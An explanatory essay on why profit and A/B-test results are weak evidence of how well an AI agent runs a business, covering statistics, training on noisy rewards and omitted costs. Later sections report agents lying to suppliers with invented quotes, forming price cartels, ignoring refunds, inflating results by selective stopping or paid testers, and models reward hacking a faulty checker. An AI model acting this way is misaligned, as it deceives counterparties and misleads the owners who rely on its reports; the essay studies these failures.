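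Conversion isn't always easier to measure than revenue. Six of the experiments counted new accounts at financial firms instead of sales, and only about one person in 1,000 opened an account. The median experiment among these six would have had to be about 1,240 times larger to tell a 10% return from zero.

Lewis and Rao warn that their results may not apply to small firms or new products, and most businesses run by agents are both small and new. To measure the effect of advertising, a well-known retailer has to detect a small rise on top of its ordinary sales. All 12 sales in MMM-Bench came through Google Ads, and the businesses were only days old, so few of those customers would have bought anything without the advertisements. A business like that needs much less data to find out whether advertising sells anything at all, but it still needs hundreds of purchases to find out which of two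 advertisements sells more.

Testing for revenue could also lead a cautious agent to reject too many harmless changes. Such an agent may show a new page to only 10% of visitors and keep the rest on the old one. Kohavi and colleagues simulated this split with two identical versions. About 5% of the simulated customers bought anything, and a few bought in large quantities. The test wrongly declared the new version worse in 5.4% of trials and better in 0.85%, when each rate should have been 2.5%. With groups of equal size, both rates were close to 2.5%.

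### When the agent runs its own tests

An agent that writes the new version, runs the test and reports the outcome can report a false win without making up any numbers, most easily by stopping the test at the first good result. The 5% false-alarm rate holds for a test evaluated once, at a time fixed in advance. If an agent checks a test of two equally good versions ten times at regular intervals and stops as soon as the difference is significant, the false-alarm rate rises to about 19%, and with 50 checks to about 32%. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that the rate approaches 100% if the test can continue indefinitely.

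Statisticians have developed tests that allow constant checking because they require stronger evidence at each look. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) compares such a method with ordinary p-values in a simulated survey where people choose between two profiles at random. The simulation checked the results after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary p-values produced far too many false alarms, while the newer method kept their rate below 5%.

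The evidence on how often people make this mistake is mixed. Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018), in *p-Hacking in A/B Testing*, estimated that about 73% of experimenters stopped a test just when a positive effect reached 90% confidence. This raised the share of false discoveries among the affected experiments from 33% to 40%. Knowledge at Wharton's *What marketers are doing wrong in data analytics* gives a lower figure for the same research, 57% of marketers, and notes that the data came from the testing platform Optimizely before it added safeguards. But *An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing*, which covers 2,270 experiments run by 242 firms on another large platform, finds essentially no sign of the practice, and simulations indicate that it would have detected even a modest amount. Firms may have learned from earlier mistakes. They also have a financial reason to interpret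 tests correctly, since they bear the consequences of what they launch.

An AI agent may help make an A/B test look more successful than it was, particularly if its user wants good news. Meta has built an agent that helps its staff retrieve and interpret A/B test results. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a number of sessions the agent recommended ways to make a result look significant, such as dropping days with unfavorable readings. Some users asked for this more or less openly, including one who wanted to know whether the new version had a significant result in any seven-day period. In a 35-day test of two equally good versions, there is about a 12% chance that at least one of the five separate weeks shows a significant win for the new version, and searching all 29 possible seven-day periods raises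 that chance further.

Meta had designed the agent so that ordinary code, not the language model, calculates every figure in its reports. That prevents arithmetic errors, but the model still chooses which figures to calculate. *Fisher-R1* (2026) describes a similar failure in scientific data analysis, where GPT-5.4 noticed outliers in a dataset but still used a method that outliers can distort, and reported an effect that wasn't there. Daley and colleagues add that human analysts used to limit such searches by being slow, whereas an agent can try another metric or time window in seconds. Meta now audits completed sessions for these searches and says that launch decisions should rest on the metrics, success criteria and duration that the team set beforehand.

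Testing many variants raises the chance of a false positive, just as checking one test's results many times does. Suppose an agent writes 20 headlines, which it can do in a minute, and tests each against its own control group. If all 20 are exactly as good as the old headline, each has a 2.5% chance of a statistically significant win, and the chance of at least one such win is about 40%.

Even an agent that runs every test properly will report some false wins, and their share depends on how many of its ideas work. Take an invented agent that tests 100 changes to a shop's website, of which ten really help. With 80% power, it detects eight of the ten. Each of the 90 useless changes has a 2.5% chance of passing as an improvement, which adds about 2.25 false wins. The false share is then:

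2.25 ÷ (8 + 2.25) ≈ 22%

If the shop has few visitors and its tests have only 20% power, the agent finds two of the good changes and reports the same 2.25 false wins, so more than half of its reported wins are false. If the shop has plenty of visitors but the agent checks each test ten times and stops at the first significant win, it reports about nine false wins, which is roughly half of its total.

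The 10% success rate in this example is realistic. Kohavi and colleagues collected estimates of what share of tested ideas really improve the target metric, and calculated what share of significant wins would be false.

| Source of the estimate | Ideas that work | False share of wins at 80% power | False share of wins at 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| Avinash Kaushik, a web analyst | 20% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
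| Bing | 15% | 15.0% | 41.5% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% | 52.9% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% | 59.0% |

In *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, Berman and Van den Bulte analyzed 2,766 experiments on a commercial platform. They estimated that about 70% of the effects were zero and that 18% to 25% of the results significant at the 5% level were false. They attribute these false results mostly to the large share of useless ideas rather than to low statistical power, so more visitors would only partly solve the problem. An agent would have a smaller share of false wins if its ideas were better than people's, and a larger share if it tested many mediocre ones. These cases are hard to tell apart from a list of significant wins unless the agent also reports the tests that failed.

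### Many customers are not many runs

A shop with 10,000 customers seems to offer 10,000 pieces of evidence about the agent that runs it. But customers, like the weeks of one run, are not independent. Events such as a holiday, a newspaper article or roadworks outside the door affect many of them together. These are shared shocks. If the results of any two customers have a correlation of r, the average over m customers has a variance of σ² × (1 + (m − 1) × r) ÷ m. It is as uncertain as an average over this many independent customers:

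m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With 10,000 customers and a correlation of 0.01, the effective number is about 99.

| Customers | Effective number at r = 0.001 | At r = 0.01 | At r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 50 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 91 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 99 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | 100 | 10 |

The effective number of customers can't exceed 1 ÷ r, however many the shop serves. When the correlation r is 0.01, going from 10,000 customers to a million raises the effective number only from about 99 to about 100.

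For a rare event such as a purchase, a correlation of 0.01 is strong. At a conversion rate of 1.7%, it means that shared shocks typically move a shop's underlying rate by 1.3 percentage points. A correlation of 0.001 means typical shifts of 0.4 points, which seems quite possible for a small business. If two agents each ran one shop with shifts of that size, a comparison of their conversion rates would reach 80% power only if the true gap were at least 1.6 points, even with unlimited customers. One agent would have to convert visitors at almost twice the other's rate, about 3.3% compared with 1.7%.

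The owner can't easily find out how large r is, either. Daily swings in sales reveal brief shocks, but they don't reveal the effect of a poor location, which lowers sales every day. To measure that effect, she would need a second shop with the same agent at another address.

Inside one shop, an A/B test largely avoids this problem, because a shared shock affects the customers of both versions. If a heat wave raises iced-tea sales by a third, it raises them in both groups, so the two prices can still be compared. But a shock can also change which version is better. A headline about last-minute gifts may win easily in December and lose in January, and a test run only in December won't show that, however many visitors it includes.

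The two versions also must not affect each other's sales. If both groups buy from the same limited stock, a version that sells well early in the day may use up the stock before the other group's customers can buy, and so look better than it is.

An A/B test within a run measures only the effect of the change being tested, because the shop has the same suppliers, opening hours and debts for both groups of customers. An agent could therefore improve results in every test it runs and still bankrupt the shop through its other decisions. If Mona, the agent at the Stockholm café, had tested two versions of the menu, the difference in results would not have shown whether ordering 6,000 napkins was a mistake, since the café had the same napkins whichever menu a customer saw.

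The result of an A/B test also depends on how good the old version was. The agent usually wrote the old page too, and if that page was terrible, the agent can report a large improvement by replacing it with an average one.

### Short actions at great volume

Outcome checks work best when an agent repeats a short action many times, each action gets a quick response, and one action has little effect on the next. Writing advertisements comes close to this. Advertisers on Facebook can let a language model suggest variations of their text, and the platform shows the ones they choose to thousands of people. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained such a model, AdLlama, on people's clicks.

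Meta used old advertisements that differed only in their text to train a model to predict which of two texts would get more clicks. A second model, AdLlama, then wrote new texts, and Meta trained it to favor those with high predicted scores. Meta compared AdLlama with an earlier model that had only learned to imitate good examples. For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers one of the two models, and they created about 640,000 ad variations. AdLlama raised the share of views that led to a click from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative increase of 6.7%.

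Meta assigned advertisers, not individual views, to the models, so the experiment has about 35,000 units of evidence even though the advertisements had far more viewers. Counting advertisers is correct because the results of one advertiser's texts depend on the same product and budget, but it makes the result less precise than the size of the experiment suggests. The p-value was 0.03, and the published standard error gives a 95% interval for the improvement of about 0.7% to 13%. The experiment had 80% power only for an improvement of about 8.7% or more. A shop owner who wants to know whether her agent writes slightly better advertisements than another cannot reach even that level of precision.

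The researchers explain that they measured clicks because purchases are much rarer and a far noisier measure. They still call the result a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment. It may well be, but text that attracts more curious people could raise clicks without raising sales, and the studies of Yahoo's campaigns suggest this would be hard to check. The advertisers also chose which suggestions to use and created 18.5% more variations with AdLlama, so the 6.7% gain came from the model and its users together.

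Some companies now let agents propose changes to much larger systems and judge those changes by live tests. In *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026), agents suggest changes to the system that ranks videos on YouTube's watch page. Quick tests on stored data filter the suggestions, and those that pass go into A/B tests with real viewers. On average, the resulting improvements beat 64% of the changes that people had launched in the previous six months by a metric for the whole of YouTube, and 73% by a metric for that part of the site. This is good evidence that agents can find useful changes when their ideas go through randomized tests with a very large audience. But the comparison is only between successful changes, so it doesn't show what share of the agents' ideas failed.

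Tests of agents at large companies can still be weak. *RecSys Factory* (2026) describes agents that worked on recommendation systems in three business lines over 78 days, and it reports the limits of its results unusually openly. The first business reported gains of 10% to 31% on one measure and 14% to 45% on another, but these ranges cover small groups of users, with no confidence intervals or correction for the number of groups. For the second business, the stated 100% probability of improvement is based on 20 trials with slightly altered settings. All 20 were positive, which is also consistent with a true rate of 84%. The result for the third business comes from a single session.

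## How much should one result change our judgement of one run?

An owner can't rerun a shop's first year. Repeating it in a simulation would show how well the agent does on average, but not directly whether it made sound decisions in the actual year, because a good agent can still manage a shop badly for a while. For example, GPT-5.5 ran out of cash on day 19 of one of its ten Business Arena runs, and the final balances of those runs don't show this.

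### Bayes' rule for a finished run

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose half of all runs are soundly managed, meaning that their main decisions made sense given what the agent knew. Sound runs end in profit 60% of the time and unsound ones 40% of the time. If a run ends in profit, the probability that it was sound is:

0.5 × 0.6 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.60

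One profit therefore raises the probability of soundness from 50% to 60%, and one loss lowers it to 40%. Each profit multiplies the odds of soundness by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, and each loss divides them by 1.5. Five independent profits with no losses multiply the odds by about 7.6, which raises the probability to 88%. Seven raise it to 94%, and it takes eight to pass 95%.

The answer also depends on what the owner believed beforehand.

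| Profits in a row | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 60% | 93% |
| 5 | 46% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 74% | 96% | over 99% |

The rows for five and eight profits are correct only if the runs are either all sound or all unsound, as they would be if one fixed set of rules had managed them all. But an agent may manage one run well and the next badly. If soundness varied independently between runs, and we knew that half of the agent's runs were sound, four other profitable runs would add nothing, and the probability that this run is sound would stay at 60%. In practice, we don't know that share, and other runs help somewhat because we can use them to estimate it.

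Five profitable months of a single run are more likely to share the same management, but they also share the same luck, such as a good location. This makes it hard to find several results that come from equally sound management but don't depend on the same luck.

The size of a profit adds some information. If profits follow a bell curve with the same spread for sound and unsound runs, the 60% and 40% imply that average profits differ by about half a standard deviation. Even an exceptionally good profit, two standard deviations above zero, would then raise the probability that the run was sound from 50% to only 73%.

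A single result is strong evidence of whether a run is sound when it is much rarer in sound runs than in unsound ones, or much more common. If 20% of unsound runs go bankrupt but only 1% of sound ones do, one bankruptcy lowers the probability that the run is sound from 50% to about 5%.

### What one run each can distinguish

Business Arena's results show how often one run of each model would put two models in the right order. If each model's results follow a bell curve, the probability of a correct ordering depends on the gap between the two averages divided by √(σ₁² + σ₂²), where σ₁ and σ₂ are the models' standard deviations. The table treats the ten-run figures that Pan and colleagues published as the true values.

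| Comparison | Chance that one run each gives the right order |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (1st) and MiniMax M2.5 (15th) | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (1st) and Claude Opus 4.8 (7th) | 89% |
| Claude Fable 5 (3rd) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (4th) | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (1st) and GPT-5.6 Sol (2nd) | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (7th) and Claude Opus 4.6 (8th) | 51% |

For two models picked at random from a similar field, the chance is about 79%. Five runs each would raise it to about 89%.

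Pan and colleagues also wrote fixed strategies that made particular mistakes on purpose, which shows how much those mistakes cost in the same simulation. A strategy that priced goods close to their purchase cost finished with an average of $35,697, while one with sensible prices finished with an average of $144,069. If both strategies varied as much between runs as a typical model does, with a standard deviation of $38,800, and each were run once, the one with bad pricing would finish with less money about 98% of the time.

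Gullibility was much harder to detect from the final balance. Simulated news reports announced changes in demand, and some were false. A strategy that acted on every report put 35.4% of the money it spent on such events into a false rumor, but still finished with $109,183, compared with $115,791 for one that waited for corroboration. Assuming the same spread as before, a comparison of one run each would favor the more careful strategy only about 55% of the time. We can detect gross failures from a single result much more reliably than modest differences in quality.

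"Sound" is also a crude label for a whole run, since one run can contain good and bad decisions of the same kind. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash worked out the full cost of delivering a product to Brazil and sold it at a 31.5% margin, but it underestimated the delivery cost of another product and sold that one at a 37% loss. The final balance combines both sales with hundreds of others.

### Outcome bias in people and in agents

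People tend to move their judgement further than Bayes' rule allows, even when they already know the odds. This tendency is called outcome bias. Baron and Hershey found that students rated the same operation higher when the patient survived, and they also tested the bias with money. In one case, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. A fair roulette wheel decided the gamble, so the result gave no new information about the odds. Yet on a scale from −30 to 30, the average rating of his decision to gamble was 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

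The result of the option he turned down also affected the ratings. Students rated his choice of the safe $200 at 15.1 on average when told the gamble would have lost, but 9.3 when told it would have won. A reviewer could make the same mistake after learning that a product the agent declined to stock had sold out at a rival shop.

The bias was weaker when people had to predict a decision maker's future competence. Baron and Hershey asked another group to rate physicians from 0 to 100 for prospective patients. These participants had said that the outcome shouldn't count, but a good outcome still raised their ratings by about three points, averaged over six pairs of cases.

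AI agents can make a similar mistake when they learn from their own runs. Many agents write a short lesson after each run and read it before later ones. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested whether such lessons turn bad luck into bad decisions. Each of 256 invented tasks offered two tools, one that had succeeded in 80 to 93% of its past runs and one that had succeeded in 50 to 70%. A scripted previous run used the better tool, which failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from this run, and a fresh session of the same model then picked a tool, given both the lesson and the full success record.

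The models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time when they were given that lesson, but only 0.4% of the time when they were given an irrelevant note instead. They had seen the same record and knew about the same failure in both cases, so the damage came from adding the lesson to the failure. A lucky success of the worse tool had almost no comparable effect.

Some of these choices were not clear errors, because in half of the tasks a model could reasonably suspect that a recent failure meant the tool was broken. The effect was about 18 percentage points in those tasks and about 4 points in the other half, where the record stated that failures were independent. Six of the eleven models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, let the bad luck affect their next choice, while Nakayashiki found at most a much smaller effect in the Claude and GPT models. Asking the writer to judge the decision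 only by what the agent had known beforehand lowered the rate of bad choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instruction for successes and failures, which also allowed the writer to say that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%.

A shop agent that reads its own notes could therefore drop a good supplier after one late delivery. The experiment tested only one lesson and one choice, so it doesn't show whether such errors build up or fade over a year.

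### What a result can add to the log

Psychologists have disagreed about when judging by results is a mistake. Hershey and Baron argued in 1992 that other studies of this habit had not shown it to be a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism relied on a probabilistic version of the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Someone commits the ordinary version by concluding that a shop's work was bad because bad work leads to losses and the shop made a loss.

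Whether a loss justifies the weaker conclusion, that the work was *probably* bad, depends on how common bad work is. Suppose, as above, that bad work loses money 60% of the time and sound work 40% of the time. By Bayes' rule, if half of all runs are sound, a run that loses money is 60% likely to be bad. If 90% of runs are sound, a run that loses money is still 86% likely to be sound, so the conclusion is wrong.

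Results may deserve more weight than a reader of the log might like, because the reader may share the agent's mistaken assumptions. If an agent orders 300 scented candles because it expects office workers to buy them as gifts, the reader may find the reasoning excellent, and only customers can show that it was wrong. The low success rates of ideas in A/B tests suggest that plausible reasoning is often wrong, since somebody presumably thought each idea was worth testing. Pan and colleagues also argue that individual business decisions are hard to judge because their effects are delayed and depend on one another, while final profit measures their combined effect.

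The argument is right about the market, but a bad result doesn't necessarily mean the original decision was bad. Baron and Hershey give the example of a deck with an unknown share of red cards, where each draw is evidence about the next. Unsold candles are likewise evidence about demand, so ordering 300 more would be a mistake even if the first order was sensible. Each product's sales are far more useful for judging demand than the shop's total profit, which popular mugs could have kept up.

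Results also deserve more weight when reviewers can't trust the log. Baron and Hershey point out that judging by outcomes is especially useful when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. An agent writes much of its own log, so a reviewer who relies on its stated reasons is trusting the agent to be honest.

### Keeping the best of many

Owners often try several agents and keep the one that earned most. A high profit usually reflects both skill and luck, and only the skill carries over to a new run. A result chosen for being the best therefore tends to overstate the true value, which is known as the winner's curse.

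The size of the correction depends on single-run reliability, the share of the variation in scores that is due to the agents and not to luck. If results follow a bell curve, then:

expected true lead = reliability × observed lead

Business Arena's single-run reliability is 0.626, so a lead of $50,000 after one run each suggests a true lead of about $31,000. This correction, called shrinkage, is smaller with ten runs each, when the reliability is 0.944 and the estimate is about $47,000.

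How much to shrink an observed lead depends on which agents are being compared and where the owner wants to use the winner. The estimated reliability among Business Arena's top three models is zero, so the best guess for an agent from that group is that most of its lead will disappear. In a new market, the $50,000 lead would shrink further, to about $20,000 if a model's advantage typically differed between markets by the hypothetical $30,000 used earlier.

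Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt a standard formula for how much the best score overstates the winner's true average:

overstatement = (1 − reliability) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of all the scores, and κ is the number of standard deviations by which the best of several bell-curve results exceeds their average. κ is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.74 for fifteen. With Business Arena's figures, an owner who gives fifteen models one run each should expect the top score to be about $41,000 too high. With ten runs each, they should expect it to be about $5,000 too high.

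If somebody picks the best of several runs of the *same* agent, that run's lead over the agent's average is all luck. The best of ten GPT-5.5 runs would typically be about $29,000 above the model's average, and the next run would on average have no lead.

Hu and Tang studied agents that make this kind of selection repeatedly. In their experiments, Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as school mathematics. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, tested them on a small set of questions, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. After many rounds with the same 16 questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those questions than on 600 others. With 256 questions, the gap was only 1 to 5 points. After the first round, only 4 to 39% of the new versions improved on the current one.

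When most proposals are harmful, a higher score isn't a good enough reason to accept one. For a single proposal, the measured gain has to exceed this threshold before the change is more likely to help than to hurt:

threshold = average harm × (noise² ÷ spread²)

Suppose proposed changes to a shop agent's instructions reduce profit by $5,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $10,000 in their true effects, and the owner compares one run with a change to one without it. With Business Arena's typical run-to-run variation, the noise in the difference between the two runs has a standard deviation of about $55,000. The run with the change would have to earn at least about $150,000 more than the other before the owner should expect the change to increase profit. With ten runs of each version, the required difference in average profit falls to about $15,000.

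This applies to a single decision. Over whole sequences of rewrites, the stricter rules that Hu and Tang tested did no better than keeping every version that scored higher, possibly because a current version with a lucky score is already hard to beat. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 questions never used for selection did remove the average bias, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. A shop owner can do something similar by giving the winner new runs and leaving out the run that got it chosen.

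### Training an agent on profit

Developers could also use profit to train the agent. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, a checker gives each attempt a score called a reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If profit is the reward, training will reinforce bad management whenever a badly managed run makes money by luck.

Random luck may do surprisingly little lasting harm. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed a common training method called GRPO, which compares each attempt with others at the same task. In their model, the direction of learning depends on one number:

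J = chance that a good attempt gets the reward − chance that a bad attempt gets it

If J is above zero, bad attempts gradually die out. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero bad attempts take over. With profits after 60% of sound runs and 40% of unsound ones, J is 0.2. If p is the share of bad attempts, σ the standard deviation of the rewards and η the size of the training steps, the share falls at this rate:

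η × (J ÷ σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

By this formula, training on such profits starts at one fifth of the noise-free speed when half of the attempts are bad. It slows to about one eighth when only a tenth are bad, but it still reaches the same end point. An agent can learn a good deal from thousands of such results, even though each one is weak evidence about its own run, because the luck averages out.

Experiments support this only in part. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty rewards. In one, a Qwen model learned mathematics while the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, which also makes J equal to 0.2. Its accuracy rose from about 5% to 72%, compared with 76% after training with correct rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed. Random errors can also lower the final accuracy when the training budget is fixed.

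Errors that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained on arithmetic with a checker that accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it and mostly still did the sums, but its accuracy stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write useless code followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy fell close to zero. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of about 64% and 0.6% respectively, compared with 86% for a correct checker. Accuracy could collapse even when the checker made few errors at the start, because training made the rewarded mistake more common.

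Systematic errors aren't always this harmful. When a checker wrongly rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model learned to avoid that format, and the error only delayed training. Gupta and Joshi also describe faulty software tests that inflated the reward without reducing the model's accuracy on other tasks.

Profit can contain both random and systematic error. Extra iced-tea sales during a heat wave are random error in training, because the agent can't cause the weather, and more runs reduce their effect. But if a simulator's customers never return faulty goods, buying the shoddiest stock will raise profit in run after run. The agent will learn to do this, and more runs will reinforce the behaviour.

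Comparing agents under the same conditions could reduce the part of a result that is due to luck. In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) calculated that when eight attempts are all correct but the checker fails one by mistake, GRPO penalizes that attempt heavily and slightly rewards the other seven. In Sakib's simulated back office, luck in the environment, such as tools that failed at random, accounted for about a third of the variation in rewards at the start of training. Giving all attempts at a task the same random events raised the final success rate by about 5 percentage points when tools failed, but did not speed up learning by the amount Sakib had set as a target in advance. A trainer of shop agents could likewise give every attempt in a group the same weather and suppliers.

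Training on chance outcomes can also make a model overconfident. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, used GRPO to train models to predict the probability of events that were partly random. In the simplest test, the models learned to predict 99%, the highest probability available, for every event with a true probability above 50%. A shop agent trained this way might be almost certain that a supplier will deliver on time when it does so only 60% of the time. The overconfidence came from the step in GRPO that divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, and removing that step fixed the problem.

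It is uncertain how far these findings apply to training on a year's profit. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of checks on long agent tasks, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, mostly on mathematics. An attempt in Sakib's back office lasted at most 21 tool calls, while a Vending-Bench 2 run takes thousands of messages to produce one reward. Jiang and colleagues considered even purchases too noisy to train Meta's advertising model on, and annual profit figures are far scarcer than purchases.

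## What can an accurately measured profit leave out?

An invented shop sells 200 lamps in January at $30 each. The lamps cost $18 each, rent and advertising come to $1,800, and on January 31 the agent in charge reports this profit:

200 × $30 − 200 × $18 − $1,800 = $600

The shop's January profit of $600 is correct to the cent. In February, 30 customers return lamps with faulty switches and get refunds totaling $900. The returned lamps are worthless, so January's sales lost $300 after refunds.

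Repeating the month many times wouldn't reveal the loss. Luck makes the reported profit vary from run to run, and averaging reduces this noise. But if every count ends before the refunds arrive, every count misses about $900, and so does their average. This is an omission. If b is the amount omitted, σ the standard deviation between runs and n the number of runs, the typical error of the average is:

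√(b² + σ² ÷ n)

With a standard deviation of $1,500, the typical error is about $1,750 after one run, $1,020 after ten and $910 after a hundred, and it never falls below $900 however many runs are added. More runs narrow the owner's 95% confidence interval around the wrong average. After a hundred runs, the interval would run from about $300 to $900, while the true average is a loss of $300.

The owner eventually pays for the refunds, but other omitted costs fall on someone else, such as a supplier who gives a discount because of a lie, and may never appear in the shop's accounts.

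### Deception and collusion in Vending-Bench 2

In September 2026, Andon Labs ran Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 alone six times each in Vending-Bench 2, which simulates a year of running a vending machine. The three models also played four games of Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing machines at the same location. GPT-6 Sol won three of those games and averaged $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. When Andon Labs read the agents' reasoning, notes and emails, it found that all three models had deceived suppliers.

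In one solo run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower amounts. It also claimed to have bought from that distributor for months, when it had done so for about three weeks. In another run, it asked its supplier to lower the price of a soda from $1.35 to $1.00, and the supplier refused. It then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched the invented quote.

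That lie would save $350 on a thousand sodas. An honest negotiator might have got the same price, and the final balance would look the same.

Grok 4.7 told one supplier that another wholesaler sold it soft drinks at $2.45, when the real price was $2.55. Its notes also included a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for and sold stock it had promised to take off sale.

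Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs needed a rule to separate lies from mistakes. It counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose. This strict rule probably misses some lies, but identifying lies under a looser rule would still require checking the log.

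Andon Labs had found similar conduct in July, when Claude Opus 5 set a record with an average balance of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) attributes this balance to the competitive arena games, but Andon Labs lists it as the average of five solo runs. Opus 5 invented competing quotes, and it proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games. It broke 11 truces, while a GPT model broke two and a Kimi model broke one. At one point it noted that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, a US law against cartels, but it later proposed that competitors set price floors and divide products among themselves.

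Opus 5 also refunded customers only $8.54 across the six games. GPT-5.6 Sol won even though it refunded $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could save money and tokens by not answering refund requests, since it saw no definite penalty.

The difference in refunds is about $108 per game, some of which may be due to different numbers of complaints. Opus 5's solo balances have a standard deviation of $2,094, if that is what the plus-or-minus figure means. If arena balances vary as much, the sample-size formula used earlier shows that detecting a $108 effect on the balance would take about 6,000 runs per agent, while a person can find the problem by reading the unanswered emails from one run.

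The balances also don't show which models lied. A dash in the table means Andon Labs' September report doesn't mention collusion for that model.

| Model | Average solo balance | Lies to suppliers | Price collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | None found | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes | None found |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes | In all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes | None found |
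| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes | Considered and rejected about 30 times |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | None found | – |

The models without known lies have the highest and the lowest balance in this group. So a high balance doesn't prove misconduct, and an honest agent can have one.

A lower balance can also hide better behavior. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored worse in Vending-Bench 2 but formed fewer cartels than earlier models, and that the company found no deception in its runs. These results don't show that honesty lowered the model's score, because its other abilities may have changed as well.

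Repeated runs can still show how common a kind of misconduct is, if somebody reads them. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations. If the runs were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%.

Cheaper soda saves the owner money even if the agent lied to get the price, as long as the supplier doesn't find out. A real wholesaler who discovers the lie may raise its prices or refuse further orders, and that could happen long after the final profit is counted.

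Rates of misconduct may also differ outside a simulation. In Opus 5's games, agents could report problems to a management address, but every email got the same automatic reply and nothing followed. An agent might behave better if complaints had consequences, or if it were sure its suppliers were real.

### One day with a live app

A trial with real users also produced deceptive behavior. In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an agent called Saul, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, took over a small iPhone app named GutCheck for 24 hours. Saul had $250 in a bank account, a $100 virtual debit card, an email address and full control of a computer. It was told to grow the business as much as possible.

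Saul began sensibly by checking the app's cash, users and subscriptions. It found several things to improve in the code but decided its time was better spent attracting users. It could not post on Reddit or on Product Hunt, a website where developers present new products, and login errors kept it from buying advertisements through Apple and Meta. The computer also ran out of memory, which stopped the agent's work for three hours, an eighth of the trial.

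As the deadline approached, Saul set up a $99.50 campaign with 50 testers on TestFi, a service that supplies paid testers, to raise the user count. It gave the testers an incentive to pay for the app. It also sent many emails to people who had joined through TestFlight, Apple's service for trying out apps before release. When a website's bot check kept it from posting in a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome, it persuaded the group's founder to post for it.

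In the last 12 hours, Saul changed the price six times. It started with a discounted plan at $4.99 a year and made the app free just before the deadline.

The app earned no new revenue, though its users rose from 61 to 66 in a day. Growth of 8% a day would double the user base in about nine days, but at the final price more users wouldn't have brought in any revenue. If the tester campaign brought in all five new users, each one cost $19.90 and would have had to subscribe for four years at $4.99 a year to cover that. The five may also have joined without Saul's help, since nobody knows how many would have joined on an ordinary day.

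The number of users is normally a reasonable sign of whether people want an app, because most people don't install things they have no use for. This no longer holds when the users are paid testers. If all 50 testers had signed up, the count would have risen 82% to 111, and it would have been accurate even if none of them wanted the app.

The trial's financial result also depends on what counts as a cost. The headline loss was $447, but the cash balance fell by only $99.50, from $350 to $250.50. That drop equals the price of the tester campaign, so Saul apparently paid for it after payment attempts with two cards failed. The remaining $347.50 of the reported loss is probably the cost of running the model. In a later trial with seven agents, Bottleneck Labs calculated a loss of nearly $3,200 by adding about $2,800 in computation to $360 in actual spending.

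The token counts make this explanation a little less certain. Saul's model processed 320.7 million prompt tokens, so $347.50 would be about $1.08 per million, while the seven later agents cost about $10 per million input tokens. Different models and discounts for repeated text could account for the gap. If the explanation is right, the business lost $99.50 from its accounts, and the day cost Bottleneck Labs $447.

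### Costs outside the count

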